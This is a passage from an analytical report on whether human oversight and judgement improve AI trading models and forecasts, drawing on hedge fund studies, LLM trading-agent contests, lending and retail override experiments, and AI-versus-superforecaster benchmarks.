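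The fund labels are too unreliable for that result to be strong evidence against having people review a model's trades. Niang (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and hedge fund performance*, a master's thesis on the same question and sample, explains that the AI group included every fund that reported using AI, even if the database listed its trading style as discretionary. People may therefore have made the decisions in some funds in the supposedly most automated group, which had only 36 funds. Ordinary systematic funds did poorly in the thesis, which is hard to explain if automation itself raises returns. Niang also notes that one combined fund may be almost fully automated and another almost fully discretionary, so the poor results of combined funds are weak evidence about any particular way of dividing the work.

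*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) used a stricter definition and newer data. It counted a hedge fund as AI-driven only if the fund's strategy description mentioned AI techniques for prediction and for generating trading signals. Across 7,896 US hedge funds, AI-driven funds beat the others by about 0.5% a month before 2017, according to a summary by the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research (*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, 2026). Since then, in data up to 2024, the difference has been statistically indistinguishable from zero.

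Even the funds that adopted AI early lost their advantage, so weaker latecomers probably did not cause the decline. It fits the usual pattern in which a strategy becomes less profitable once competitors learn it. The decline also suggests that the large gap in Grobys and colleagues' sample, which begins in 2006, may come largely from the sample's early years.

Chen and colleagues also found that AI-driven funds earned about 0.35% a month more than other funds run by the same adviser. This is a better test than comparing unrelated firms, because funds with the same adviser are likely to share some staff, technology and risk controls. However, most AI-driven funds trade liquid instruments in macro markets, while the adviser's other funds may trade something quite different.

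The latest version of the paper offers little evidence that AI funds all make the same trades. Returns for pairs of AI-driven funds had an average correlation of 0.021, compared with 0.124 for pairs of other funds in the same strategy category. But a draft from the previous August, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds. Because the result reversed between drafts, the question isn't settled. AI-driven funds also managed only about $12 billion in 2024, so they may not yet be large enough to crowd a market.

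*Man versus machine* (Swedroe, 2022) describes a smaller study, in which Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren compared 15 US mutual funds that used machine learning to pick shares with 611 discretionary ones from November 2017 to December 2019. The AI funds did better than the human-run funds, but not significantly better than the market. Their main advantage was lower trading costs, because they replaced 31% of their holdings a year, against 72% for the discretionary funds. A firm could get much of that benefit without any AI by limiting how often its managers trade.

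*Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) gives some support to the case for people working with AI. It compares how returns changed after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 at hedge funds that adopted generative AI and at those that did not. Adopters earned 1.8% to 3.5% a year more after adjusting for risk. The gain came from funds with staff skilled in AI, and from ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies. Smaller, younger and less active hedge funds did not gain significantly. Since the benefit depended on the staff, AI seems to have complemented human skill rather than replaced it. But funds choose whether to adopt, and a fund that hires AI specialists may be improving in other ways at the same time.

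### What fund returns leave out

Hedge funds choose whether to report to a database, and many wait until they have a good record. The database may then add their earlier returns, a practice called backfilling, which makes young funds look better than they were. Harvey and colleagues excluded backfilled returns, and Chuang and Kuan's 2025 study dropped each fund's first 12 months. Niang kept them, arguing that the effect would be negligible over a relatively short period. The effect seems more likely to be substantial, because backfilling matters most when a group consists of a few young funds, as the AI group did early in the sample. Niang also points out that AI has advertising value in such databases, so some funds may have exaggerated their use of it.

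Failed funds cause a similar distortion if they disappear from the data. Suppose ten funds earn 4% on average, and two of them close after losing 10% each. The eight survivors average 7.5%. All three research teams that compared hedge fund trading styles included dead funds to try to avoid this. But Chuang and Kuan also required at least 36 months of returns, which removes funds that failed quickly. Successful funds can go missing too, because a fund that has as much money as its strategy can handle no longer needs to advertise and may stop reporting. It is hard to know which style benefits more from these gaps.

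The comparisons also can't isolate the effect of human judgement, because people design and supervise systematic funds too. HFR's definition of a systematic macro fund requires only that individuals have little or no influence over the portfolio's positions. A fund would still count as systematic if people stopped it in a crisis, and any gain from the stop would count towards systematic funds' returns.

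Investors can therefore learn something about the two styles from fund returns, but a firm can learn very little from them about whether its own traders should override its model. The two styles may exploit different opportunities, so a good discretionary manager would not necessarily improve a systematic fund.

### Live contests between AI agents

LLM trading agents allow a cleaner test because they can choose trades with almost no human involvement. Several groups have had them trade at live market prices, so the agents cannot know the outcome in advance.

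*When Agents Trade* (2025) presents Agent Market Arena, a platform on which agents traded individual shares and cryptocurrencies for two months. One agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 trading Tesla shares, and another reached 2.45 trading bitcoin. The t-statistic is the annualized Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years traded, so two months of trading give the bitcoin result a t-statistic of only 1.0.

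The Tesla result has a t-statistic of 2.6. That would be impressive for a single agent chosen in advance, but the winner of a contest may just be the luckiest. If 20 agents with no skill traded independently for two months, the best would on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.6. After a year, the figure would still be 1.9. A rising market would push these numbers higher, since an agent can earn a good ratio just by holding a rising share.

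*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows 3,505 agents that traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. They all ran on the same language model and traded the same 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative tokens. A second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money and did worse than a benchmark of retail traders. The study is one of the few with real money at stake, but thousands of similar agents in one market over three weeks are not thousands of independent tests, because a single fall in prices can affect them all.

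The US share-trading contest in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) began on 19 November 2025. Each agent had $10,000 of simulated capital and could trade every hour. Simulated orders don't move market prices, so the profits may shrink in real trading when many users send the same order at once.

### Repeating the test

A live contest also can't be rerun, so a model released later can't be tested on the same days. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, therefore ran the same test many times on historical data. Agents based on six language models managed a simulated $100,000, choosing once a week among 56 large US companies. They traded through the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026, when the market rose. Wang analysed 91 runs in total.

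Two runs with the same model and market, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. That is weak evidence by itself, since a single run would need an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests the agents had little or no skill. Wang also replaced each share the agents traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' choices ranked on average at the 54th percentile of the random ones, and choices made without skill would average the 50th.

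A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in the 2026 period, while no model averaged more than 8.1% and a fund tracking the S&P 500 index returned 12.1%. The rule also beat every agent in 2020, although choosing from companies that are large today inflates the returns of any strategy tested on that year. The agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash, even though they had no jobs to lose. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at the low point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

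A language model tested on historical data may have memorized what happened. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual movements was 0.69, far above the 0.10 that Kahn calls great for a genuine forecaster. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Wang hid company names and dates in many of the runs to reduce the advantage from memorization, and the agents still showed no skill.

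Mistiming news in a backtest can also create false profits. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because some headlines came out after the closing price at which the rule supposedly traded. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

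Wang's models were small to mid-size, but *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a task closer to a quantitative researcher's job. Each model designed a strategy for mainland Chinese shares using feedback from 2022 and 2023, then had to leave it unchanged for 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio holding equal amounts of every share in the market. One year in one market is too little evidence to rule out skill, but the results give no sign that stronger models have solved the problem.

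Neither study included human traders, so the agents' failure to beat the market does not mean that a person would have done better. A supervisor watching the 2020 crash might have approved every sale. Wang did find that one form of human control worked reliably, a limit set in advance. GPT-5.6 Luna had no skill at picking stocks, but when instructed to hold 30% in cash if markets looked uncertain or hostile, it kept less of its money in stocks in all six paired comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average. The portfolio's largest fall from a previous peak shrank by 9.4 points.

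## Does adding human judgement to a model's forecast improve it?

Researchers can test human judgement more directly with forecasts than with fund returns, because they can forecast the same outcome with and without the human contribution and check which forecast is closer. In the stock market, adding analysts' forecasts to a machine-learning model made it somewhat more accurate and prevented many of its worst errors.

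In that study, however, a model set the weight given to the analysts' opinions. Reviewers at a trading firm can usually override the model, and people with that power have a mixed record. Lenders who could override a credit model improved on it, but retail buyers with the same power reduced their company's profits.

### A contest with stock analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of a company's future share price. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a machine-learning model, which they call an AI analyst, to make competing forecasts from public information.

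The researchers gave the model four kinds of data, according to a 2021 draft by Cao and colleagues. Company data included past share prices, returns and earnings. Industry data included the strength of competition, and economic data included inflation, industrial production, oil prices and interest rates. The fourth kind was text from companies' official filings, which software scored for how positive or negative the wording was. A later version added news and social media, according to the researchers' account in IR Magazine's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). The researchers left out analysts' forecasts so that the model could not copy the analysts it was competing against.

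For each year, the researchers trained the model on the previous five years and gave it data available up to the day before the analyst's forecast. A forecast for June 2010 came from a model trained on 2005 to 2009. The forecast with the smaller absolute error counted as better, so if a share ended the year at $100, a model's forecast of $108 would beat an analyst's forecast of $115. The draft used year-end prices, whereas the published version uses returns over 12 months.

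In the published version, the model won 54.5% of the contests between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), an article from the university where Cao works. Analysts tend to be too optimistic, so the researchers reran the contest after correcting the human forecasts for bias. Maryland Smith Research reports that people then won 46.5% of the time, which leaves 53.5% for the model. Alpha Architect, an asset manager that summarises academic research, puts the model's share after the correction at 54.5%, the same as before. On either figure, bias explains little of the model's lead.

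The size of the lead depends heavily on the model. In the draft, an ordinary linear regression beat only 19.3% of analysts' forecasts, and the researchers kept improving their model until they were confident that it could beat analysts as a group. Choosing a model this way may overstate its win rate. Even the final model in the draft won only 49.2% of comparisons with the 3.9% of analysts who had outperformed for five years.

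The lead also varied from year to year. The draft's model beat the analysts in 64.4% of contests in 2011 and 37.8% in 2013. US share prices ended 2011 roughly where they had started and rose strongly in 2013, so optimism probably hurt the analysts in 2011 and helped them in 2013. Forecasts made in the same year are not independent tests, yet the draft treats a lead of a few points over 652,659 forecasts as almost impossible to explain by luck.

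### Where analysts did better

Analysts did relatively well on companies with many intangible assets, such as research, know-how and a strong team. They also did relatively well on small companies whose shares rarely trade, and on companies in financial distress or facing rapid changes in competition. Analysts at large brokerage firms were more likely to beat the model, perhaps because such firms attract better analysts and give them more resources. The model had the advantage when a company published a lot of information.

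This partly supports Lei's claim that people read company news in context. An analyst who has followed an industry for years may have a fair idea of whether a company's research team is any good, which is hard to judge from a balance sheet.

The evidence on distress is weaker than it sounds. In the draft, an industry counted as distressed whenever its return was negative, which includes many ordinary bad years. Maryland Smith Research mentions the pandemic as an example of the unfamiliar situations in which people outperform models, but the study's data end in 2018. The sample does include the 2008 financial crisis, but a single crisis is little evidence.

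### Letting the model weigh the human forecast

The researchers combined the two by adding analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs and retraining it. In the draft, the added inputs were the consensus of forecasts from the previous 90 days and a measure of their error. The combined model was closer to the outcome than the original in 54.8% of cases, according to Alpha Architect. In the 2023 version that IR Magazine describes, it beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts.

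A win rate doesn't measure how large the errors are. Suppose one model is wrong by 10% on each of ten shares, and another is wrong by 9% on six of them and 15% on the other four. The second model has a 60% win rate, but its average error is larger, at 11.4%. The result on extreme errors is therefore more informative for a trading firm, which can lose more on one very bad forecast than it gains from many slightly better ones. The combined model avoided about 90% of the extreme errors that analysts made and 40% of those that the original model made. Much of the 90% may come from the machine's own accuracy, so the 40% is the better measure of what the analysts added.

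Nobody had a veto in this arrangement. The model learned from past results how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts, and it could correct for their biases. For example, the median analyst forecast in the draft was 5.2% too high, a bias that a model can learn to subtract. A manager who overrides a trade because of the same forecast passes the whole bias on to the portfolio.

Analysts lost to the model more often on companies that published a lot of information, yet in the draft's results their forecasts added just as much to the combined model for these companies as they did for others. The combination formula predicts this when the weaker forecaster has information that the stronger one lacks.

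A trading firm would find it hard to get the same benefit from its own reviewers. The combined model used a consensus forecast, in which individual analysts' mistakes partly cancel out, while a single portfolio manager's mistakes aren't averaged with anyone else's. The model also learned from hundreds of thousands of past forecasts, far more than an investment committee will ever produce. The firm can instead buy analysts' published forecasts and feed them to its model, which then benefits from human judgement without anyone approving trades.

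Better forecasts do not guarantee better trades. In 2023 the researchers reported on a portfolio that bought shares when the model was more optimistic than the analysts and bet against them when it was less optimistic. The portfolio earned an abnormal return of 8% to 14% a year. That return measures the value of following the model instead of the analysts, not the value of combining them.

Cao and colleagues also looked at analysts who had machine help but made the final forecast themselves. Suppliers had begun selling new kinds of data on some companies, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, which software has to process before use. After such data became available, analysts covering those companies improved relative to the original model. The gain was concentrated among those whose employers had hired staff with AI skills. However, the original model didn't have the new data, so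 the gain may be due more to the data than to human judgement.

### Lenders with a slider

The clearest evidence for letting people adjust a model comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that lent to nearly 500,000 customers. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. The system uses that prediction to calculate a score between 0 and 100 and recommend a credit line, which is the most the customer may owe.

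On 30 November 2018, about half of the suppliers received a new slider, set to the recommended credit line, which they could move up or down. The instructions were to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers with the slider departed from the model by 18% more than the control group. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit towards customers whom the model rated as riskier without lending more in total. Payment defaults fell by 13% more than in the control group, and the suppliers sent fewer debts to collection agencies. If they had been guessing, late payments should have risen. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), confirms the fall in credit risk and also reports a larger rise in sales orders.

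The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private companies that used social media, the suppliers with the slider did no better than the control group. Human knowledge seems to have helped only where the model had very little information. One supplier, for example, had noted that a customer promised to pay eventually because they were grateful for generous terms at the start of the relationship.

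These results need some qualification:

- The control group also used judgement. Before the experiment, the average loan already differed from the recommended line by 62%, so the study compares more discretion with less, not people with a pure model.
- A default meant only that a payment became up to 30 days late, and the researchers followed outcomes for just two months.
- They chose the groups of customers to compare without registering a plan beforehand, which raises the risk of finding patterns by chance. A separate machine-learning analysis was meant to reduce that risk.
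- Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

Human adjustments are probably less useful in share trading than in trade credit. Suppliers visit customers, take their orders and hear about their plans, and they are allowed to use what they learn. In the United States, public companies generally may not give important unpublished information to selected investors, so a trader rarely has a comparable advantage. Funds mostly trade the shares of listed companies, and the slider had no detectable benefit for that group, although few of the customers in the sample were listed. Unlike a trader, a supplier also doesn't have to know more than the market. The closest parallel in finance is probably private lending or the bonds of obscure companies, where a fund may know the borrower and prices change slowly.

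In the 2019 draft, suppliers with the slider had worse payment results on customers that many suppliers were competing for, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales. The published version reports that the slider's effects were stronger in competitive markets, so it is unclear whether discretion helped or harmed credit quality there. The draft still raises a problem that also applies to trading, which is that a person may be pursuing a different goal from the one the model was designed for. A portfolio manager who reduces a risky position might be protecting the fund or a year-end bonus.

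How a firm asks people to use their judgement also seems to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Such encouragement may counter automation bias.

### Retail buyers and demand planners

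Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha found a less favourable result in a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's merchants, who decide what to stock, could override its software's data-based recommendations. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Merchants' overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. A likely explanation is that the software had little sales history for new products and plenty for old ones. If so, the retailer would do better to let merchants override the software only on new products. The result fits the lending study, in which people also helped where data were scarce.

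George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests another division of labour for the retailer. Buyers would choose which products to stock, and the algorithm would distribute them among the stores. This would use buyers' knowledge of how products are likely to sell and give them more time to negotiate with suppliers and look for new products. A trading firm could similarly have people decide which markets a model may trade and let the model set the size of each position. People might, for example, keep the model out of a newly listed share until the model has enough data.

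Companies that plan production from sales forecasts provide many more overrides to study. Software makes the first forecast, and planners adjust it for things they think it leaves out, such as an upcoming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from supply-chain companies to find out which adjustments helped. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards optimism.

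Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that planners at the four companies they examined also adjusted forecasts too often. They ask whether forecasts would suffer if planners made half as many adjustments and spent the time saved talking to colleagues. Accuracy might even improve if the adjustments they still made were the ones with a specific reason behind them.

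A later analysis with more data was only slightly more encouraging. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically made forecasts more accurate and less biased for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. A company that allowed no adjustments would have avoided the work of making them, but its forecasts would have been less accurate for roughly half of its products and more accurate for the rest. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the size of the gains and losses, and on what planners cost.

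Demand planners have some advantages over traders. They may know about a promotion because their own company is planning it, and nobody trades against their forecasts. If planners with inside knowledge improve the forecasts for only about half of their products, there is little reason to expect traders who routinely adjust a model's forecasts to do better.

The bias could take a different form in trading. A sales planner may raise forecasts because the company hopes to sell more. A trader who can buy or sell short has no equally obvious reason to be optimistic about prices in general, but may be too optimistic about positions they already hold. A firm can check for this by comparing how often its overrides enlarge or shrink positions, and how much each kind has earned.

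### The average across 106 experiments

Mixed results are normal in other fields too. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. The analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

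If people are right 70% of the time, AI 80% and the two together 76%, adding AI has helped the people. Vaccaro and colleagues call this augmentation. They reserve the term synergy for a combination that beats both people alone and AI alone, and on average they found none. A trading firm with a working model should care about synergy, because its alternative to the combination is the model alone. In this example, adding people would lower the firm's accuracy from 80% to 76%.

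Combining people with AI was more likely to help in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Since combinations fell short overall, losses in other tasks must have outweighed those gains. A person who is better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to accept its advice. To improve the model's forecast, a weaker forecaster has to recognise broken-leg cases, where they know an important fact that the model lacks.

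The stock-analyst study seems to contradict this pattern, because the analysts were slightly less accurate than the model but still improved its forecasts. The difference may be in who combines the forecasts. A statistical model can give a weak forecast a small weight and apply it consistently, which people find hard. But the studies also differ in their tasks, their participants and the skill of the AI, so they don't prove that the results depend on who makes the final decision. The lending experiment shows that people can do well when they make the final decision if they have information of their own.

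The experiments are also dated, since Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI models have since become much more capable, so people now outperform them at fewer tasks. If the same pattern holds, fewer combinations of a person and an AI will beat the AI alone, unless people have become better at knowing when to rely on it.

### Closer tests for trading

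None of the field experiments above let a portfolio manager or trader overrule a trading model. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to investment. The researchers worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice that people and AI produced together. They examined whether the bank's customers benefit, which depends on both the quality of the advice and whether customers follow it. A trader's override, by contrast, takes effect without having to convince anyone.

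*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a financial technology company whose loan officers make the final decision based on AI recommendations. It describes earlier evidence as suggesting that human expertise is still valuable when information is noisy, needs interpreting in context or is hard to put into a database. The last of these conditions probably matters less now, because language models can process a loan officer's written notes as easily as a table of figures.

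The same doubt applies to the stock analysts' advantage. Cao and colleagues explained it partly by the fact that models at the time couldn't reason, so they struggled to learn from rare events. A modern language model can work through a restructuring plan or compare a company's troubles with those of companies that failed before. These abilities may have narrowed the analysts' lead, but the trading agents in Wang's tests had similar abilities and still showed no skill at choosing shares.

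Rerunning the contest with a modern language model on the original data would not be conclusive, because the model may have memorized what happened to the shares between 2001 and 2018, as Wang found for 2022. Researchers would have to collect new forecasts from people and models and wait a year to check each 12-month forecast. Running the test for several years would be better, because the win rate varied a lot between 2011 and 2013.

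A trading firm could measure whether its reviewers' vetoes help by ignoring a random tenth of them. Similar experiments have been run in retail pricing. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments that varied whether a company carried out the price changes its managers proposed. The first selectively blocked these changes across 32,000 products in 12 countries. Researchers can then compare similar proposals that did and did not go ahead, rather than products that managers worried about with products they ignored.

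## Can people judge policy and geopolitical shocks better than models?

Lei lists macro judgement first among human strengths, and people probably do have this advantage over a model that uses only past prices. But AI systems built on language models can also read the news, and they now forecast political and economic events about as well as expert human forecasters, at least over a few months.

### When a spread stops reverting

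Suppose a pairs-trading model covers two power companies, one of which burns gas and the other coal. For years the gas company's shares have cost about $2 more than the coal company's, with a standard deviation of $1. In the classic model that *Human-AI Synergy in Statistical Arbitrage* describes, random shocks push the spread away from its mean m, and it returns at a speed κ. If it starts at s₀, its expected value after t days is

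m + (s₀ − m)e^(−κt)

With κ = 0.1 per day, half of any gap closes in about seven days. At a spread of $4, the model sells the gas shares and buys the coal shares, for an expected profit of $1 per pair within a week.

Now parliament passes a tax on coal emissions that lowers the coal company's value by $5 a share. The spread's mean rises from $2 to $7, so the spread should no longer be expected to return to $2. If investors take a few days to work this out, the model sells the spread at $4 on the way up and loses $3 per pair. Many versions sell more as the spread widens, because a wider spread is supposed to be a better opportunity. Selling one more pair at $5 and another at $6 would double the total loss to $6.

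Updating the model on recent data helps only slowly. Suppose it estimates the spread's mean and standard deviation from the last 250 trading days. Fifty trading days after the spread jumps to $7, the estimated mean has risen only to $3 and the standard deviation to about $2.20. The spread still looks 1.8 standard deviations too wide, so a rule with a threshold of 1.5 keeps signalling a trade. The signal stops about 67 trading days after the jump, or more than three months.

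Anyone who has read the law would recognise a broken-leg case and cancel the trade at once. A crude limit could give some of the same protection. If the firm stops trading any pair whose spread exceeds four standard deviations, it gets out at $6 without knowing anything about coal. But a person can act before the spread has moved that far.

More data would not solve the problem, because shocks are rare. Twenty years of daily prices provide about 5,000 observations but only one pandemic that closed much of the world economy. If a share rose by 4% on average after three past tariff announcements, with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error of that average is 5.8%, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. People have no more past cases to learn from than the model does, but they can reason from how a tax or tariff works.

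A shock can also make separate trades move together. If a portfolio holds N equal positions, each with volatility σ and a correlation of ρ with every other, the portfolio's volatility is

σ√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

An equally weighted portfolio of 100 uncorrelated positions, each with volatility σ, has a volatility of 0.1σ. If the correlation between positions rises to 0.3, the portfolio's volatility rises to 0.55σ, more than five times as high. A model that estimates correlations from calm years will therefore take positions that are far too large.

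Finally, some facts are in no dataset, such as a minister's private intention to drop the coal tax after an election. Language models have reduced the number of such facts by making speeches, draft laws and local newspapers usable as data, but they still have no access to intentions that nobody has written down.

### Forecasting the vote is only the start

A person trading on the coal tax before the vote needs separate skills to judge the chance that it will pass, estimate its effect on the two share prices, and decide how much to bet. Suppose the spread between the two prices will widen to $7 if the tax passes and return to $2 if it fails. A current spread of $5 then implies a 60% chance that the tax passes. An analyst who correctly puts the chance at 80% can buy the gas shares and sell the coal shares. The trade gains $2 if the tax passes and loses $3 if it fails, for an average profit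 of $1.

If the tax lowers the coal company's value by only $3.50, the spread rises to $5.50 when the tax passes. The trade then gains 50 cents in four cases out of five and loses $3 in the fifth. It loses 20 cents on average, even though the analyst was right about the vote and right that the market underestimated the tax's chance of passing.

The size of the bet depends on how much the fund can bear to lose. With the same forecast, a $10 million fund that will accept a 1% loss if the tax fails can hold about 33,000 pairs, while one that will accept only a 0.2% loss can hold about 6,700.

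The investment firm Elm Wealth tested how well people trade when they know the news in advance (Elm Wealth, 2024). In November 2023, it gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each to trade US shares and long-term government bonds on 15 days from 2008 to 2022. For each day, they saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page, with stock and bond prices blacked out. About half lost money.

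*Importance of position sizing* (2025), by the Indian broker Zerodha, reports that participants in a trading game called the market's direction correctly only 51.5% of the time. Some used borrowed money to bet 20 or even 60 times their capital, and 16% lost everything. Five experienced traders played the same game and made 130% on average. Zerodha attributes their results to better bet sizes, but five people are too few to prove it.

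In a simplified version of the game, a player who is right more often than not can still lose money by taking positions that are too large. Suppose every bet gains or loses 1% of the position, and the player is right 51.5% of the time. Capital grows fastest in the long run with positions of (2 × 0.515 − 1)/0.01 = 3 times capital. With positions of 20 times capital, the typical player loses about 1.4% of capital per bet, or 19% over 15 bets.

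### Funds in March 2020 and April 2025

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. US shares had been falling since late February and reached their low on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve promised open-ended bond purchases. A model trained on earlier recessions had no examples of governments closing an economy on purpose.

The data company Preqin (2020) compared systematic and discretionary commodity trading advisers (CTAs), funds that trade futures on commodities, currencies, interest rates and share indices. Discretionary CTAs were 6.86 percentage points ahead for the year to date. Preqin suggests that algorithms struggled because familiar price patterns broke down, and that algorithms betting that prices would return to their mean were often on the wrong side and may have had to cut their losses.

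Over three years, the human-run funds led the systematic funds by only 0.26 points a year, or about 0.8 points in total. They led by 6.86 points in 2020 alone, so the systematic funds must have been about six points ahead over the rest of the period. An investor who held discretionary CTAs for all three years got protection in the pandemic but almost no extra return overall.

The tariff shock of 2025 reversed much faster. On 2 April, President Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs on imports from most countries, and share prices fell steeply. On 7 April, a false headline about a pause briefly sent them up. On 9 April, Trump paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and US shares had one of their biggest daily gains on record.

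A reversal like this is hard on trend followers, including many CTAs. They sell after prices fall, so they may be betting on a further fall when prices rebound. Hedge funds lost so much that April that JPMorgan's strategists were still using the losses as a point of comparison a year later, in Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Hedge Funds Hit by Worst Drawdown Since April* (2026). A person could have avoided being caught by the rebound only by predicting one man's change of mind to within a few days, since anyone who expected no pause would have sold too.

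Fund returns cannot show whether overrides helped in either episode, as was also true in the longer comparisons of trading styles. A firm would have to publish its shadow portfolio for those weeks to show whether they did.

### Two more shocks in early 2026

Quantitative funds had another bad start in January 2026. Systematic funds that buy some shares and bet against others lost about 1% in the first half of the month, their weakest ten days since October, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Quant funds focused on US shares lost about 2.8% over two weeks, according to UBS. Renaissance Technologies' two largest funds had each lost roughly 4% by 9 January, and Schonfeld's quant-only strategy was down 3.9% by 16 January, according to Briefly's *Renaissance, Schonfeld,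 and Engineers Gate stung in a shaky start for quants* (2026).

The main cause seems to have been crowding, not politics. Funds with similar signals had bought and bet against the same US shares, so when some reduced their positions, they moved prices against the rest. The trade site HedgeCo's *2026 Challenging for Quant Hedge Funds* (2026) also cites short squeezes in low-quality companies as a cause. In a short squeeze, a rising price forces investors who have bet against a share to buy it back, which pushes the price up further. A supervisor with a good sense of what rival funds owned might have helped, but following the political news would have given no particular advantage.

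The war with Iran caused a geopolitical shock in March. JPMorgan's strategists calculated that by 11 March, CTAs were in their worst stretch in almost a year. Human stock pickers did no better. Goldman Sachs data in investingLive's *Hedge funds suffer worst drawdown since 2022 as volatility hits markets* (2026) show that funds whose managers choose shares by studying companies lost just over 5% on average in March, while systematic strategies held up better.

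This reverses the pattern of 2020, although the two comparisons cover different kinds of fund. JPMorgan traced the share pickers' losses to large holdings in Europe and Korea and small ones in software. Managers had chosen many of these positions before the war, so the losses reflect what they already owned more than how well they judged the war. The same is true of the discretionary CTAs' good result in 2020. A fund can also do well in a shock because it happened to hold little risk that month.

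### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests offer a better test of judgement because everybody answers the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

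The benchmark for human forecasting is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The hedge fund firm Bridgewater built one of the first AI systems to reach that level. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten agents independently search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches to resolve them, and changes the average only if its confidence is high. A statistical correction then moves the answer away from 50%, because language models' estimates tend to be too close to it.

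The researchers used questions from ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and added 1,610 harder ones from a prediction market. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 92 cents implies a probability of about 92%. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | The 76 of these with a market price | Harder market questions, 1,610 |
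|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.145 | 0.104 | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 | 0.074 | – |
| Market price | – | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| AIA Forecaster and market price combined | – | 0.079 | 0.106 |

The system's accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters', but on the harder questions it was less accurate than the market price. Those questions covered politics, economics and AI, and all resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. The period began on the day of the tariff announcement, so it included some of the turmoil in which people are supposed to do well. Traders set the prices, and some of them may have used AI.

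Combining the AI's forecasts with the market's gave a score about 4% lower than the market's alone. The best mix put a third of the weight on the AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%). The AI was the weaker forecaster but still improved the combined forecast, just as stock analysts improved the forecasts of a more accurate model. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

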